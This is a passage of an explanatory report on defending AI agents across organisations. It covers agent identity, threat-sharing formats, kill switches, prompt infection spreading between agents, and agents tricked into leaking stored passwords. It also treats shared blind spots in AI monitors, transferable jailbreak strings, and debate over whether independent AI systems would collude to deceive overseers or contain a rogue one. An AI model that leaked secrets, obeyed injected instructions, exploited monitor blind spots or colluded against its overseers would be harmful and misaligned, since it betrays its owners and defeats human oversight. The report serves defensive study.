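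The public log also lets the bank spot an agent that somebody else has registered in its name. GoDaddy and HOL, two companies involved in the project, have proposed publishing a short fingerprint of the entire log at intervals. Changing an old entry would change the fingerprint, so the log's operator couldn't do it unnoticed.

The Agent Name Service joined the Linux Foundation on 10 November with seven specification documents and eleven supporting organisations, according to GoDaddy's *Linux Foundation Welcomes Agent Name Service* (2026). GoDaddy, which sells domain names, has three of the five seats on the steering committee. The project must hold an election within a year, and after that no company may hold half or more of the seats. The drafts sent to the internet's main standards body have no formal standing there.

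The Linux Foundation (2026) said in its June announcement that the service would let people verify whom an agent represents, what permissions it has, and whether its code has changed. It's FOSS describes a narrower service that establishes who the agent is and leaves the receiving system to decide what the agent may do. The hospital would know that the warning came from the bank's agent but would still need its own rule for how to respond.

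This system gives each version of an agent its own name. That partly addresses what Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* calls "identity drift", in which an agent's abilities change while other organisations go on trusting it as before. A versioned name helps only if the owner registers a new version whenever the model or its instructions change, and checking that the owner has done so would require something like attestation.

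Identity also has to include whom the agent is acting for. OAuth, a standard many websites already use, lets a person give a program access to an account without sharing the password. The login service issues a token that allows certain actions for a limited time. A bank employee could give the agent a token that lets it read update logs but not customers' accounts.

*Back to the Future*, from the US technical standards agency NIST, points out that many people share their own passwords with agents. When an agent uses a person's password, the logs can't show whether the person or the agent acted. Many access tokens also work for anyone who holds them. Newer kinds work only for a sender that can prove it has a particular key. If the poisoned package had copied one of these newer tokens from the hospital without the key, the thief couldn't have used it.

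Authority becomes harder to trace when one agent passes work to another. Suppose the code host's agent is allowed to withdraw packages. An attacker without that permission may be able to persuade the agent to withdraw one. Security specialists call this a "confused deputy" attack, because the agent uses its legitimate authority for someone who lacks it. SANS, a security training organisation, warns that any MCP connection can lead to such an attack if the agent's permissions are too broad. MCP relies on OAuth but doesn't govern how owners store or manage OAuth tokens.

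NIST began work on standards for agents with a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), which drew more than 600 responses. In response to a separate NIST request for information, the OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains login standards, warned that agent systems need detailed answers from identity infrastructure that is still maturing. On 27 October NIST published ten principles in Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026).

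Under these principles, as Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises them, every agent has its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it. Its access is limited, temporary and easy to cancel, and people become involved when an action could have more serious consequences. The system keeps what an agent is allowed to do separate from what it decides to try, and it keeps a record of the agent's actions that the agent can't alter. Stopping a confused deputy takes several of these measures together.

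NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet all ten tenets, and it plans demonstrations and a practical guide to close the gaps. For defence across owners, the project's scope may be a bigger limitation. According to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*, NIST did not aim to cover outside agents from untrusted sources, though it might do so later. An agent from a bank that the hospital has never dealt with comes close to that description, so the hospital could follow NIST's guidance carefully and still not know how to treat it. Reid and colleagues also list agent identity standards among the missing pieces that other controls depend on.

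The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) makes the popular recommendation to give each agent a unique identity that soon expires. This limits how long a stolen identity is useful, but an agent cannot build up a record of reliable warnings under an identity that lasts ten minutes. The short-lived identity therefore has to be linked to a lasting one, such as that of the bank that owns the agent.

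### Describing what happened

Once the hospital's agent has identified the sender, it has to interpret the message. In STIX, the bank's warning would contain an "indicator", which gives a pattern to look for, such as the malicious file's fingerprint, and the dates between which it applies. Linked records would describe what the package does and which server it contacts. TAXII lets the bank's sharing centre keep these records in a collection that members' systems check for new entries. A hospital that checks every 15 minutes would receive the warning, on average, seven or eight minutes after it was added.

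If the bank turns out to be wrong, it can mark the record as revoked, and software that follows the standard can stop applying it. This is an advantage over a phone call or a blog post. In July, such a correction could have reached every organisation that had started to block Modal, if they had been using the format.

STIX also lets the sender state how confident it is, but an attacker can state complete confidence in a false claim. A standard should therefore also require the bank to attach its test results.

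A recommendation to delete the package doesn't give the hospital's agent permission to do so, because that permission comes from the hospital. The current version of STIX can include advice in prose but can't express it as an action for machines to carry out. Other standards can express commands, but the receiving system still has to check them against its owner's rules.

A common format may also go unused. The US government runs a free service that exchanges threat records automatically in STIX. In 2024, the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported that the number of records shared through the service fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, largely because one important federal contributor stopped sharing.

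Failures of AI systems are harder to describe than malicious files, because an agent that exceeds its instructions has no equivalent of a file's digital fingerprint. A useful report would include the model and its version, the agent's instructions, its tools and permissions, what it did, and how its owner stopped it. In 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, proposed a common framework of 29 items for reporting AI incidents. It suits governments that want to compare incidents over the years, but a hospital would need a much shorter report within minutes.

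Even the definition of an incident is in dispute. In mid-October 2026, three US agencies, including NIST, published guidance on incidents during the training and testing of advanced AI. In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (TechRadar), a co-founder of the security company Mitiga objects that the definition leaves out actions caused by prompt injection or a backdoor. This distinction may make sense for a developer that has the agent's records, but without them Hugging Face could not have known in July whether the attack met the definition. A report format for victims should therefore let them leave the cause blank and add it later.

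According to the same article, four developers disclosed roughly 30 incidents between July and October, about half of which reached an outside party. In one incident, which resembled the poisoned package, a security company and 14 other systems installed a malicious package that came from an AI agent. The critic sells incident response, so he has a commercial interest in victims' preparations, but the delays he lists are long. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after one breach, and Google took about four months to confirm another. A better format might save a recipient half an hour of interpretation, but that matters little if the sender waits months to notify them.

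### Withdrawing access everywhere

Suppose the hospital installed the package before the warning arrived, and the attacker now controls its agent. That agent may hold tokens for the bank, the code host and many other services. The hospital has to tell each service to stop accepting the agent. If ten services each have a 95% chance of acting promptly, there is a 40% chance that at least one won't (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

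A common signal would let the hospital tell all of them at once. The OpenID Foundation already has a general standard, the Shared Signals Framework, that lets one organisation notify others that a login is no longer safe. Recipients must subscribe beforehand, and they decide how to respond.

The identity company Okta and the software company ServiceNow want open standards for a kill switch that would let an owner cut off an agent on every platform. The Paypers reports that Okta can already block new token requests from agents that act beyond their intended scope, using decisions made in ServiceNow's software. The two companies' wider alliance includes Anthropic, OpenAI, Amazon Web Services and Nvidia. The cross-platform kill switch is still an aim, and the alliance's products currently run through ServiceNow's own control system. An open standard would also have to serve organisations that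 don't buy that system.

Blocking new tokens doesn't by itself cancel the ones an agent already has. At the average pace of the July attack, one recorded action every 22 seconds, an agent could take more than 160 further actions with an hour left on its token, but only about 14 with five minutes left. Short-lived tokens therefore make a kill switch much more effective. Neither measure recovers data the agent has already sent elsewhere.

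A kill switch is also a tempting target, because anyone who can trigger it falsely can disconnect a hospital's agents from all their suppliers at once. The safest rule is that an owner can cut off its own agents everywhere, and any service can refuse an agent on its own systems, but neither can order a third party to do so. The bank could then stop dealing with the hospital's agent immediately and send its reasons to the code host, which would make its own decision. This is slower than a universal switch, but it limits the damage one mistaken or dishonest member can do.

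### What a common standard can cost

A flaw in a shared protocol can affect everyone who follows it correctly, not just one company's customers. In 2017, Belgian researchers found a weakness in WPA2, the standard that protected most Wi-Fi networks. The mistake was in the standard itself, so even devices that implemented it correctly were vulnerable. Manufacturers could fix it through updates, but many older devices never received one. If an agent protocol checked signatures incorrectly, an attacker might be able to forge the bank's warning to every member of a defence group. Agents that share code or models can also fail at the same time, even if the protocol is sound.

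A shared channel can also spread malicious instructions. Lee and Tiwari showed in *Prompt Infection* (2024) that an instruction could copy itself from one language-model agent to another, even when the agents didn't share all their messages. Labelling messages from other agents reduced the spread when combined with other safeguards. The experiments used older models, so they show that such spread is possible, but not how likely it is today.

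A common standard could make the problem worse by connecting each agent to more partners. Suppose a compromised agent contacts three partners, and each has a 20% chance of obeying the instruction and passing it on. On average it takes over 0.6 more agents, so the outbreak usually dies out after affecting two or three. If a common protocol connects each agent to nine partners instead, a compromised agent takes over 1.8 more at first, and the outbreak grows. The group would have to reduce each partner's chance of obeying from 20% to below 11% to stop it.

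The format can help with that if the hospital's agent acts only on fixed fields, such as the package's name, version and fingerprint. A separate model with no tools or permissions could read any free text and summarise it for a person. This would slow the hospital's response to attacks that no field covers.

Protocols should also keep secrets away from agents where possible. SC Media's *Phishing the agent* describes tests by Okta in which an agent asked to fill in a form for an invented business entered all its stored passwords and keys. Another agent refused to reveal a token in a chat but could be persuaded to post a screenshot that showed it. Okta sells identity controls, so it has an interest in these results, but its remedy is sound because an agent can't reveal a secret it never had. A separate program can attach the token after the agent has written its request.

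Early standards may preserve weak choices. The first version of MCP had no common method of authorisation. Its maintainers added one in 2025, after developers had started building servers. Bank cards show how long a weak choice can last. The head of the FIDO Alliance, which develops login standards, recalls in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that cards with magnetic stripes had no security for individual transactions. By 2014, US card fraud had passed $16 billion. The industry there moved to chips only after that, years later than in other countries. Shops had little reason to buy new terminals while customers still had the old cards, and banks had little reason to issue new cards while shops still had the old terminals.

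He uses this history to argue for open standards now, but it also gives some reason not to settle them too soon. MCP's numbered extensions are a reasonable compromise, since owners can replace one part without replacing everything. Owners still need to set a date after which they will refuse the old version, because otherwise an attacker can pretend to support only that version and get the weaker protection.

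Finally, organisations can come to treat passing an assessment as the goal. The US retailer Target met the payment card industry's security standard in September 2013. About two months later, thieves got in with a contractor's stolen login and took the details of some 40 million cards. The standard may still have prevented other breaches, but nobody can count those. A hospital could likewise comply with a standard for AI agents and receive every warning in the right format, yet have nobody on duty who is allowed to act on it.

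NIST sees a similar risk in asking people to approve too many actions, because they learn to click "allow" without reading. One alternative it points to is an approved plan, where a person reviews the intended steps before the agent begins.

### How to tell whether a standard helps

A defence group could test whether a standard protects its members by running an exercise with real and false warnings, in which some members use the standard and others rely on their existing methods. Counting the organisations that have adopted the standard doesn't show this. The agents should run models from several developers, and the members should include at least one small clinic. The limits in the table are suggestions, and a group should set its own before the exercise begins.

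| What the organisers test | The standard helps if |
|---|---|
| Agents from different developers read the same warning | At least 95% identify the right package, version and sender |
| Members receive a true warning about a poisoned update | The slowest member is safe sooner than with existing methods |
| An attacker sends forged, outdated and false warnings | Members shut down no more harmless systems than before |
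| An owner reports that its agent is compromised | Every service refuses the agent within five minutes |
| One agent starts to send malicious instructions | It takes over fewer than one other agent on average |

The slowest member matters because removing the package is a weakest-link task, so the average could improve while the clinic remained exposed. The false warnings matter just as much, because a standard that made agents act faster on every warning would do well on the true one but cause damage on the false ones.

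A one-day exercise can't test whether members will repair the standard itself. To test that, the group could publish a minor but compulsory update and measure how many members still accept the old version after 90 days. If many do, a serious flaw in the protocol would leave those members exposed for at least 90 days.

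## When do shared code and shared models improve defence?

A flaw in a shared protocol or shared code can affect everyone who uses it. The bank, the hospital and the code host all use the poisoned package because sharing software is cheaper than writing it three times. Repairing a flaw in that software once protects all three, but if an attacker finds the flaw first, the same attack works against all of them.

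Security specialists call widespread reliance on the same code a monoculture, after the practice of planting one crop across a whole region. The term now also covers widespread reliance on one AI model.

### The argument over Windows

In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) argued that the dominance of Microsoft Windows put society at risk. Windows accounted for 94% of the operating systems sold to US consumers in 2002. Worms, programs that copy themselves from one computer to the next, spread quickly because nearly every computer they reached had the same flaw.

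A company can guard against random faults by keeping spare machines, since two machines rarely break down at once. But a spare doesn't help against an attack that exploits a flaw both machines share. Geer and colleagues concluded that only a mixture of different systems limits such an attack.

The trade association that published their work had campaigned against Microsoft for years, although the authors had reached their conclusions independently. Geer lost his job at a security consultancy after the work was published, according to CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006).

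Dave Aucsmith, then at Microsoft, replied in Geer and Aucsmith's *Monopoly Considered Harmful* (2003) that diversity is expensive, because a company with several operating systems has to buy and maintain each one and write a version of its own programs for each. He pointed out that airlines fly few types of aircraft to save money, even though one design defect could ground a whole fleet. He thought computers should have different defences, such as firewalls and antivirus software, but use standard interfaces.

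Maintaining several different systems can also weaken security. A hospital with two technicians can probably keep one system up to date better than three systems. Geer answered that a monoculture also imposes a hidden burden, because administrators have to work harder and harder to protect it.

Later evidence supports part of Geer's case. *OS Diversity for Intrusion Tolerance* (Garcia et al., 2011) compared about 15 years of recorded flaws in 11 operating systems. Excluding application flaws, more than half of the 55 possible pairs shared at most one remotely exploitable flaw. An attack that works on one system can therefore fail on another with a separate history, at least if it relies on a recorded flaw.

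Microsoft adopted a simple form of diversity in 2006, when it announced that Windows Vista would load its code at random positions in memory. Every computer still ran the same program, but an attack that relied on knowing the code's location would usually crash the program instead of taking it over. This doesn't stop attacks that don't need to know the location.

### Ten owners and one flaw

Suppose ten owners each have a reviewer with a 30% chance of finding a given flaw before attackers do. If each owner has its own codebase, with a different flaw in each, each owner is exposed 70% of the time. If all ten share one codebase and all ten reviewers examine it, they miss its flaw only 2.8% of the time (0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.028). But if only one reviewer examines the shared code, all ten owners are exposed together 70% of the time.

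| | Average number of owners exposed | Chance that all ten are exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Ten codebases, one reviewer each | 7 | 2.8% |
| One codebase, ten reviewers | 0.28 | 2.8% |
| One codebase, one reviewer | 7 | 70% |

If ten reviewers check the shared code, sharing reduces the average number of exposed owners. It doesn't make a complete failure more likely, because all ten reviewers have to miss a flaw whether or not the code is shared. If only one reviewer checks the shared code, sharing leaves the average unchanged and makes a complete failure 25 times as likely. The owners save money in both cases, so they may not notice which arrangement they have. Free riding makes it more likely that they have only one reviewer.

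The example leaves out how attackers choose their targets. Shared code reduces the number of flaws they need to reach all ten owners from ten to one. If a flaw costs 50 to find and each victim brings in 20, a single owner's separate codebase isn't worth attacking, but an attack on the shared code brings in 200. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) finds the same effect in a model of AI agents, where the risk of a system-wide failure grows with the number of users if the attacker's gain grows with that number and its costs don't.

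Extra attention from attackers makes it less likely that reviewers will find the flaw first. In the example, pooling ten reviewers would still leave fewer owners exposed on average unless each reviewer's chance of finding it first fell from 30% to below 3.5%. That is a wide margin, but it depends on all ten reviewers looking for the flaw.

Separate code also gives less protection when the owners' systems trust one another. The group is then only as secure as its weakest system, and at least one of the ten codebases is almost certain to be exposed.

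### Heartbleed, Log4j and CrowdStrike

The Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* gives two examples of a single defect affecting software everywhere, Heartbleed and Log4Shell. Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, a free program that encrypts internet traffic. A visitor could send a server a short message, claim it was longer, and ask for it back. The server returned the message plus whatever was next to it in memory, which could include passwords and keys.

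The flaw was in released versions of OpenSSL for two years before researchers disclosed it in April 2014. It affected about half a million secure websites when it was disclosed. At the time, OpenSSL had one full-time developer and received about $2,000 a year in donations. Only one colleague had reviewed the faulty code before accepting it, which is very close to the case in the bottom row of the table.

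Log4Shell, disclosed in December 2021, was a flaw in Log4j, a free component that many programs use to record events. If an attacker got certain text into the record, for example by typing it into a login form, Log4j could download and run a program from the attacker's server. Volunteers released a fix within weeks of learning of the flaw, but it was incomplete, so they had to release more.

A repair to shared code protects all its users only if they all know they need it. Finding every copy of Log4j took longer than repairing it, because companies had often installed it inside other products without knowing. One US government department spent 33,000 hours on its response, and a federal review board predicted in 2022 that vulnerable copies would remain in use for a decade or longer.

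In July 2024, CrowdStrike, whose security software runs deep inside Windows, sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million computers. No attacker was involved. Staff had to repair many of the computers by hand, airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed treatment. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then most of the damage was done.

Fewer than 1% of Windows computers crashed, so a monoculture can be dangerous with far less than Microsoft's market share if important organisations have the same supplier. Their spare machines often didn't help because they ran the same security software, which is the reason Geer and colleagues had given. If CrowdStrike had first sent the update to 1% of those 8.5 million machines and waited an hour, the faulty update would probably have crashed only about 85,000.

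### Pooled repair in 2026

AI has since made it much cheaper to review code. Language models' scores on CyberGym, a test of finding software flaws, rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 to give selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public. The project began with about 50 partners, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more in June. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the original partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software by late May. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older model.

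Anthropic also searches open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and use. It reports what it finds to the projects' maintainers, who are often volunteers. The table gives the totals Anthropic (2026) published for 2 November.

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
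| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Repaired | 629 |

Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports to maintainers without an outside check, so not all the reported flaws are among the confirmed ones.

Maintainers had repaired about 12% of the flaws reported to them. In June, the Atlantic Council cited earlier totals of 1,596 reported and 97 repaired, or 6%. The share doubled, but the number of reported flaws without a known repair tripled to almost 4,500. At the pace of repair since June, clearing them would take more than three years even if nobody reported another. The true backlog may be somewhat smaller, because some maintainers repair flaws without announcing it and some reports describe flaws that need no repair.

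In May, Anthropic put the average time to repair a serious flaw at two weeks. The true average is probably longer, since this figure can't include flaws that had not yet been repaired. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time.

Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, has followed the project critically. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he counts only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, which is separate from the totals above. Two months earlier, he had reported 202 in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026).

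Anthropic updates the ledger in occasional batches, so 15 is a poor measure of recent progress. Garrity found 442 published flaws that he could credit to Anthropic, more than twice the ledger's count of fixes. Attackers are known to have used only two of them. Perhaps defenders found the flaws before attackers did, or most of the flaws were little use to attackers.

The quality of the reports is also in dispute. The outside firms confirmed 94% of the candidates they reviewed. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). But of the 34 that VulnCheck broke down, curl's developers had rejected 19, accepted six as minor and not yet judged nine. Curl is a carefully reviewed project and isn't typical, but its maintainers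 still spend time on wrong reports.

Outsiders can't yet check most of the totals. Schneier, who co-wrote the 2003 argument against monoculture, objected in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that Anthropic was asking the public to trust figures without details. The ledger partly addresses his objection because it includes a digital fingerprint for each finding it lists, which outsiders can use to check the details when Anthropic releases them.

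The Athena coalition tries to pool repairs to software flaws as well as the search for them. The software company Chainguard launched it on 15 June with members including JPMorganChase, Cisco and Cloudflare. Chainguard (2026) warned that every company would otherwise make its own repaired copy of the same software, and nobody would know which flaws remained in which copy.

A member reports a flaw through an encrypted portal. Chainguard removes duplicates, works out which versions are affected and builds a repaired version before the flaw becomes public. Security companies in the coalition receive early details so that they can block attacks on customers who can't update yet. Athena then passes the repair to Akrites, a Linux Foundation project that works with maintainers and can look after important software that no longer has a maintainer.

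Athena reported 20,000 findings and more than 2,000 patches at its launch. Three weeks later, Chainguard's *Expanding Athena* reported 40,000 findings. In September the company still reported totals of more than 40,000 findings and 2,000 patches, or about one patch for every 20 findings. A single patch can cover several findings, but the totals suggest that findings arrived faster than repairs.

Public disclosure has been slower still. Chainguard promised its first disclosures for July, then scheduled about 50 for 28 September. It chose low-risk flaws that maintainers had already fixed in the newest version of their software but not in older ones. In The Hacker News' *The Flood is Coming And The Pipes Were Already Full* (2026), the company says that responsible disclosure on this scale was harder than producing the repairs.

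Chainguard gives Athena's members repaired versions 30 days before the flaws are disclosed. This is a good reason to join, but during those 30 days the repairs protect only the members. A dishonest member could also use a repaired version to find the flaw and attack everyone else. A coalition that repairs common code privately must therefore choose its members carefully and keep the private period short.

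Repair is quickest when the organisation that finds the flaw also controls the code, as Mozilla did. Anthropic reports that companies using its Claude Security tool, mostly on their own code, repaired over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Volunteers have much less capacity. *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026) reports that messages to OpenSSL's security inbox rose from about nine to roughly 70 a month. Chainguard's chief security officer told Poireault that banks had found flaws they weren't equipped to fix. More AI reviewers won't help these projects much until somebody also pays for maintainers.

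### Five monitors with one blind spot

Poireault also describes a complaint by Linus Torvalds, the founder of Linux, that researchers using the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws. Duplicate reports waste maintainers' time and suggest that the researchers also miss the same flaws. If all ten reviewers in the code example used copies of one model that always found and missed the same flaws, they would do no better than one reviewer, and the common code would be exposed 70% of the time instead of 2.8%.

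The same thing can happen to the AI monitors that watch for attacks. Suppose five owners each have a monitor that misses a given attack 20% of the time, and an alarm from any one of them protects everybody. If the monitors' mistakes are independent, all five miss an attack only 0.032% of the time (0.2⁵).

Now suppose that half of each monitor's 20% comes from a common blind spot. One attack in ten falls into it, and all five monitors miss that attack. Each monitor independently misses one in nine of the other attacks, which keeps its total at 20% (0.1 + 0.9 × 1/9). The chance that all five miss is

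0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)⁵ ≈ 10%

This is about 300 times the figure for independent monitors, although no monitor has become worse. Adding a hundred more monitors with the same blind spot would still leave it at 10%. Nagaraj and Lee call this kind of limit a detection floor.

The effect is different when the owners guard separate systems and don't exchange warnings. If the same attack hits all five systems, a shared blind spot changes how the breaches are distributed, but the expected number is still one (5 × 0.2).

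| | Independent mistakes | Half from a common blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Expected breaches | 1 | 1 |
| No owner breached | 33% | 50% |
| All five owners breached | 0.032% | 10% |

The owners with a common blind spot are more likely to all escape harm, but also more likely to all fail together. An owner that cares only about its own system should be indifferent, because its risk is 20% either way. Society may still care whether failures happen together, because if one hospital's computers fail, ambulances can go to another, but not if all the hospitals in the city fail at once.

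A common model can still be the better choice if it is good enough. Suppose the best available model misses 5% of attacks, half of them because of a blind spot shared by every copy. If five owners all use it, an attack on all of them causes an average of 0.25 breaches, compared with 1 if they use five unrelated models that each miss 20%. But all five owners are breached 2.5% of the time with the common model, compared with 0.032% with the unrelated ones. The common model therefore suits owners who defend themselves separately and can survive a joint failure. A group that pools its warnings does better with the weaker but varied models.

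Pooling alarms from several monitors also produces more false alarms. If five independent monitors each raise a false alarm on 2% of harmless events, at least one of them will do so on nearly 10% of harmless events. Monitors that make the same mistakes flag fewer harmless events between them, so a group that switches to varied models will need more time to check alarms.

These calculations treat attacks as random, but attackers repeat whatever works. Once they find the blind spot, they can aim every attack at it, and the chance that all the monitors miss an attack rises from 10% towards 100%. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that monitoring can't remove a shared weakness and that the remedy is to limit reliance on any one model in advance. Their paper is preliminary and its numbers are illustrative, so it doesn't show how large the weakness is in practice.

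### Do separate developers make separate mistakes?

Engineers once hoped to make software reliable by having several teams write the same program and letting the versions vote. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such versions fail independently. Students at two US universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Knight and Leveson ran each version on a million test cases.

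Twenty-three of the programs were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times as many as expected if their failures were independent. In later work, the researchers found that some programmers had made the same error, while others had made different errors in the same difficult parts of the problem. Separate teams' programs can therefore fail on the same cases even if they share no code.

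Separate versions can still improve reliability. In 1997, Les Hatton calculated from the same data that three versions voting together would be about 45 times as reliable as one average version. If the versions had failed independently, they would have been more than 800 times as reliable.

Developers of language models share far more than those students did. They train on much of the same public text, use similar methods and sometimes train one model on another's output. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of exam questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Had they picked at random among three wrong options, they would have matched a third of the time.

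Models from the same developer or with the same architecture shared more errors. Larger and more accurate models also tended to share errors, even when they came from different developers. A group that buys the best model from each of five companies may therefore get less diversity than it expects.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Their measure of similarity adjusts for how often two accurate models would agree simply because both are right. In a simplified version, two models that are each right 90% of the time would by chance both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions (0.9² + 0.1²). If they actually do so on 91%, which is halfway between 82% and 100%, their similarity is 0.5. Goel and colleagues also found that models acting as judges favoured answers from models similar to themselves. A monitor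 might likewise be too lenient with an agent built on a similar model.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues (2025) extended the evidence to questions without a right answer. They asked each of 25 models for a metaphor about time 50 times, and most answers described time as a river or a weaver. The identical choices made by copies of Claude in Anthropic's experiments are an extreme case of the same tendency.

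These studies used exam questions and metaphors rather than attacks, and none measured how often security monitors miss the same intrusion. Zou and colleagues (2023) came closer in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. They used open models to develop strings of text that make a model ignore its safeguards, then tried the strings on commercial models they couldn't inspect. The attacks worked up to 88% of the time on GPT-3.5, 54% on GPT-4 and only 2% on Claude 2.

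The researchers suggested that the attacks worked so well on OpenAI's models partly because one of the open models had learned from ChatGPT's output. These models are old, so the percentages are weak evidence about today's. But the gap between 88% and 2% shows that the same attacks can succeed far less often on another developer's models, and that whether one model was built from another or trained on its output may matter more than whether the same company sells both.

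### When sharing is worth the risk

Shared code improves defence when enough people review and repair it. In the ten-owner example, the shared code would be exposed 49% of the time with two reviewers and 17% of the time with five, so a group benefits a lot even when only some owners contribute. After Heartbleed, technology companies pledged about $3.9 million over three years to support neglected open-source projects. Such funding now has to cover maintainers' time as well as the search for flaws, because the search is now the smaller expense.

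Repairs also have to reach owners before attackers can use the flaw. The Atlantic Council reports that Mythos Preview turned recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and Windows into working attacks within hours, for about $2,000 each. Suppose an attack appears one day after a repair becomes public. If owners take a week on average to install repairs, and are equally likely to do so at any moment, 87% are still exposed when the attack appears. If they take six hours on average, 2% are. A clinic that can't update that quickly needs someone to block the attack at the edge of its network, as Athena's security partners plan to do.

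Owners should keep their detectors different even when they share everything else, much as Aucsmith recommended, though not every detector has to differ. If one of the five monitors in the example were replaced by one that also misses 20% of attacks, but whose misses are unrelated to the others', the chance that all five miss an attack would fall from 10% to 2%. Even an unrelated monitor that misses 40% would reduce it to 4%. This monitor could be a fixed rule, a program that looks for unusual network traffic or a person, any of which would probably have less in common with the other monitors than another language model would. The Open Secure AI Alliance argues that open tools make it easier to switch models and suppliers, but this would add little diversity if members all kept the same default model.

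A group can measure a shared blind spot by testing its monitors on the same simulated attacks. If two monitors each miss 200 out of 1,000 attacks and their misses are independent, both will miss about 40 of the same attacks. With the half-shared blind spot in the example, both would miss about 111. The tests should include new kinds of attack, since monitors that look independent on familiar attacks can still share an untested weakness.

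Finally, owners should stage updates, installing them on a few machines before the rest. This applies to models and their instructions as well as to ordinary software. Staging limits the harm from a faulty update but leaves the remaining machines exposed for longer. Assuming that the first machines reveal any fault, waiting is worthwhile if

chance of a faulty update × cost of an outage > chance of an attack during the wait × cost of a breach

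If one update in 100 is faulty and a breach does ten times as much harm as an outage, the owners should delay installing an update only if the chance of an attack during the delay is below one in 1,000. Most routine updates probably meet that condition. A fix for a flaw that attackers are already using doesn't, so the group should agree beforehand on a much shorter delay for emergencies and on who can declare one.

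## Would many independent AI systems hold a rogue one in check?

Using monitors from several developers makes it less likely that they all miss the same attack. Some writers apply similar reasoning to AI as a whole, arguing that the world would be safer with many independent AI systems than with one or a few, because the others would contain any system that went rogue. A rogue system is one that causes harm its owner hasn't authorised and resists attempts to stop it. The idea resembles the balance of power between states, in which no country can dominate because the others would combine against it.

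### Four versions of the argument

David Brin, a physicist and science-fiction writer, argues in WIRED's *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else* (2023) that only rivalry has ever restrained powerful people, as when opposing lawyers or competing companies expose one another's misconduct. He expects people to become too slow to catch AI systems that cheat, so he proposes rewarding the systems for reporting one another, for example with extra memory or computing power. The systems would need to be separate individuals of roughly equal strength, each with a registered identity tied to a particular piece of hardware. People and other AI systems would refuse to deal with any system that lacked a registered identity.

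Brin says he doesn't know whether independent AI systems would hold a rogue one in check. In *Contemplating Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he suggests that powerful AI systems might choose mutual accountability because it produces more wealth and invention, but he accepts that it may be less stable than a hierarchy.

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, makes a narrower claim in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He considers how people could get reliable answers from untrusted AI systems far more capable than themselves. Some systems would propose plans, others would look for faults, and people would decide. The usual objection is that the systems would secretly agree to deceive people. Drexler replies that designers can control the conditions on which such collusion depends, which he lists in a later article, *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*.

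| | Collusion is easier | Collusion is harder |
|---|---|---|
| **Number of systems** | Few | Many |
| **If one system defects** | The others can still succeed | The whole scheme fails |
| **Similarity** | Shared histories and aims | Different histories, opposed aims |
| **Communication** | Any two can communicate | Few, restricted channels |
| **Decisions** | Repeated and visible to the others | Made once and mostly hidden |
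| **Knowledge of these conditions** | All the systems have it | They lack it |

Drexler's argument is about systems that answer questions within an arrangement someone has designed. The bank, the hospital and the code host have no common designer who could restrict communication between their agents or give those agents opposing aims.

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has argued in interviews and online that well-behaved AI systems would take down badly behaved ones, much as police forces deal with criminals. He expects large, well-funded groups to build systems specialised for this.

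Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, doesn't expect a safe balance to arise by itself. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he proposed speeding up technologies that favour defence, such as secure software, vaccines and air filters, so that people could be safe without any one group having to dominate the rest.

### The critics

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI for more than two decades, rejects the idea that many independent AI systems would hold a rogue one in check. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he expects that 20 systems with different aims, all far more intelligent than people, would cooperate with one another and leave humanity out, since they would all lose by fighting. He thinks they could make reliable deals by reasoning about one another's code, as simple programs can, but people couldn't take part because they can't reason reliably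 about code that complex.

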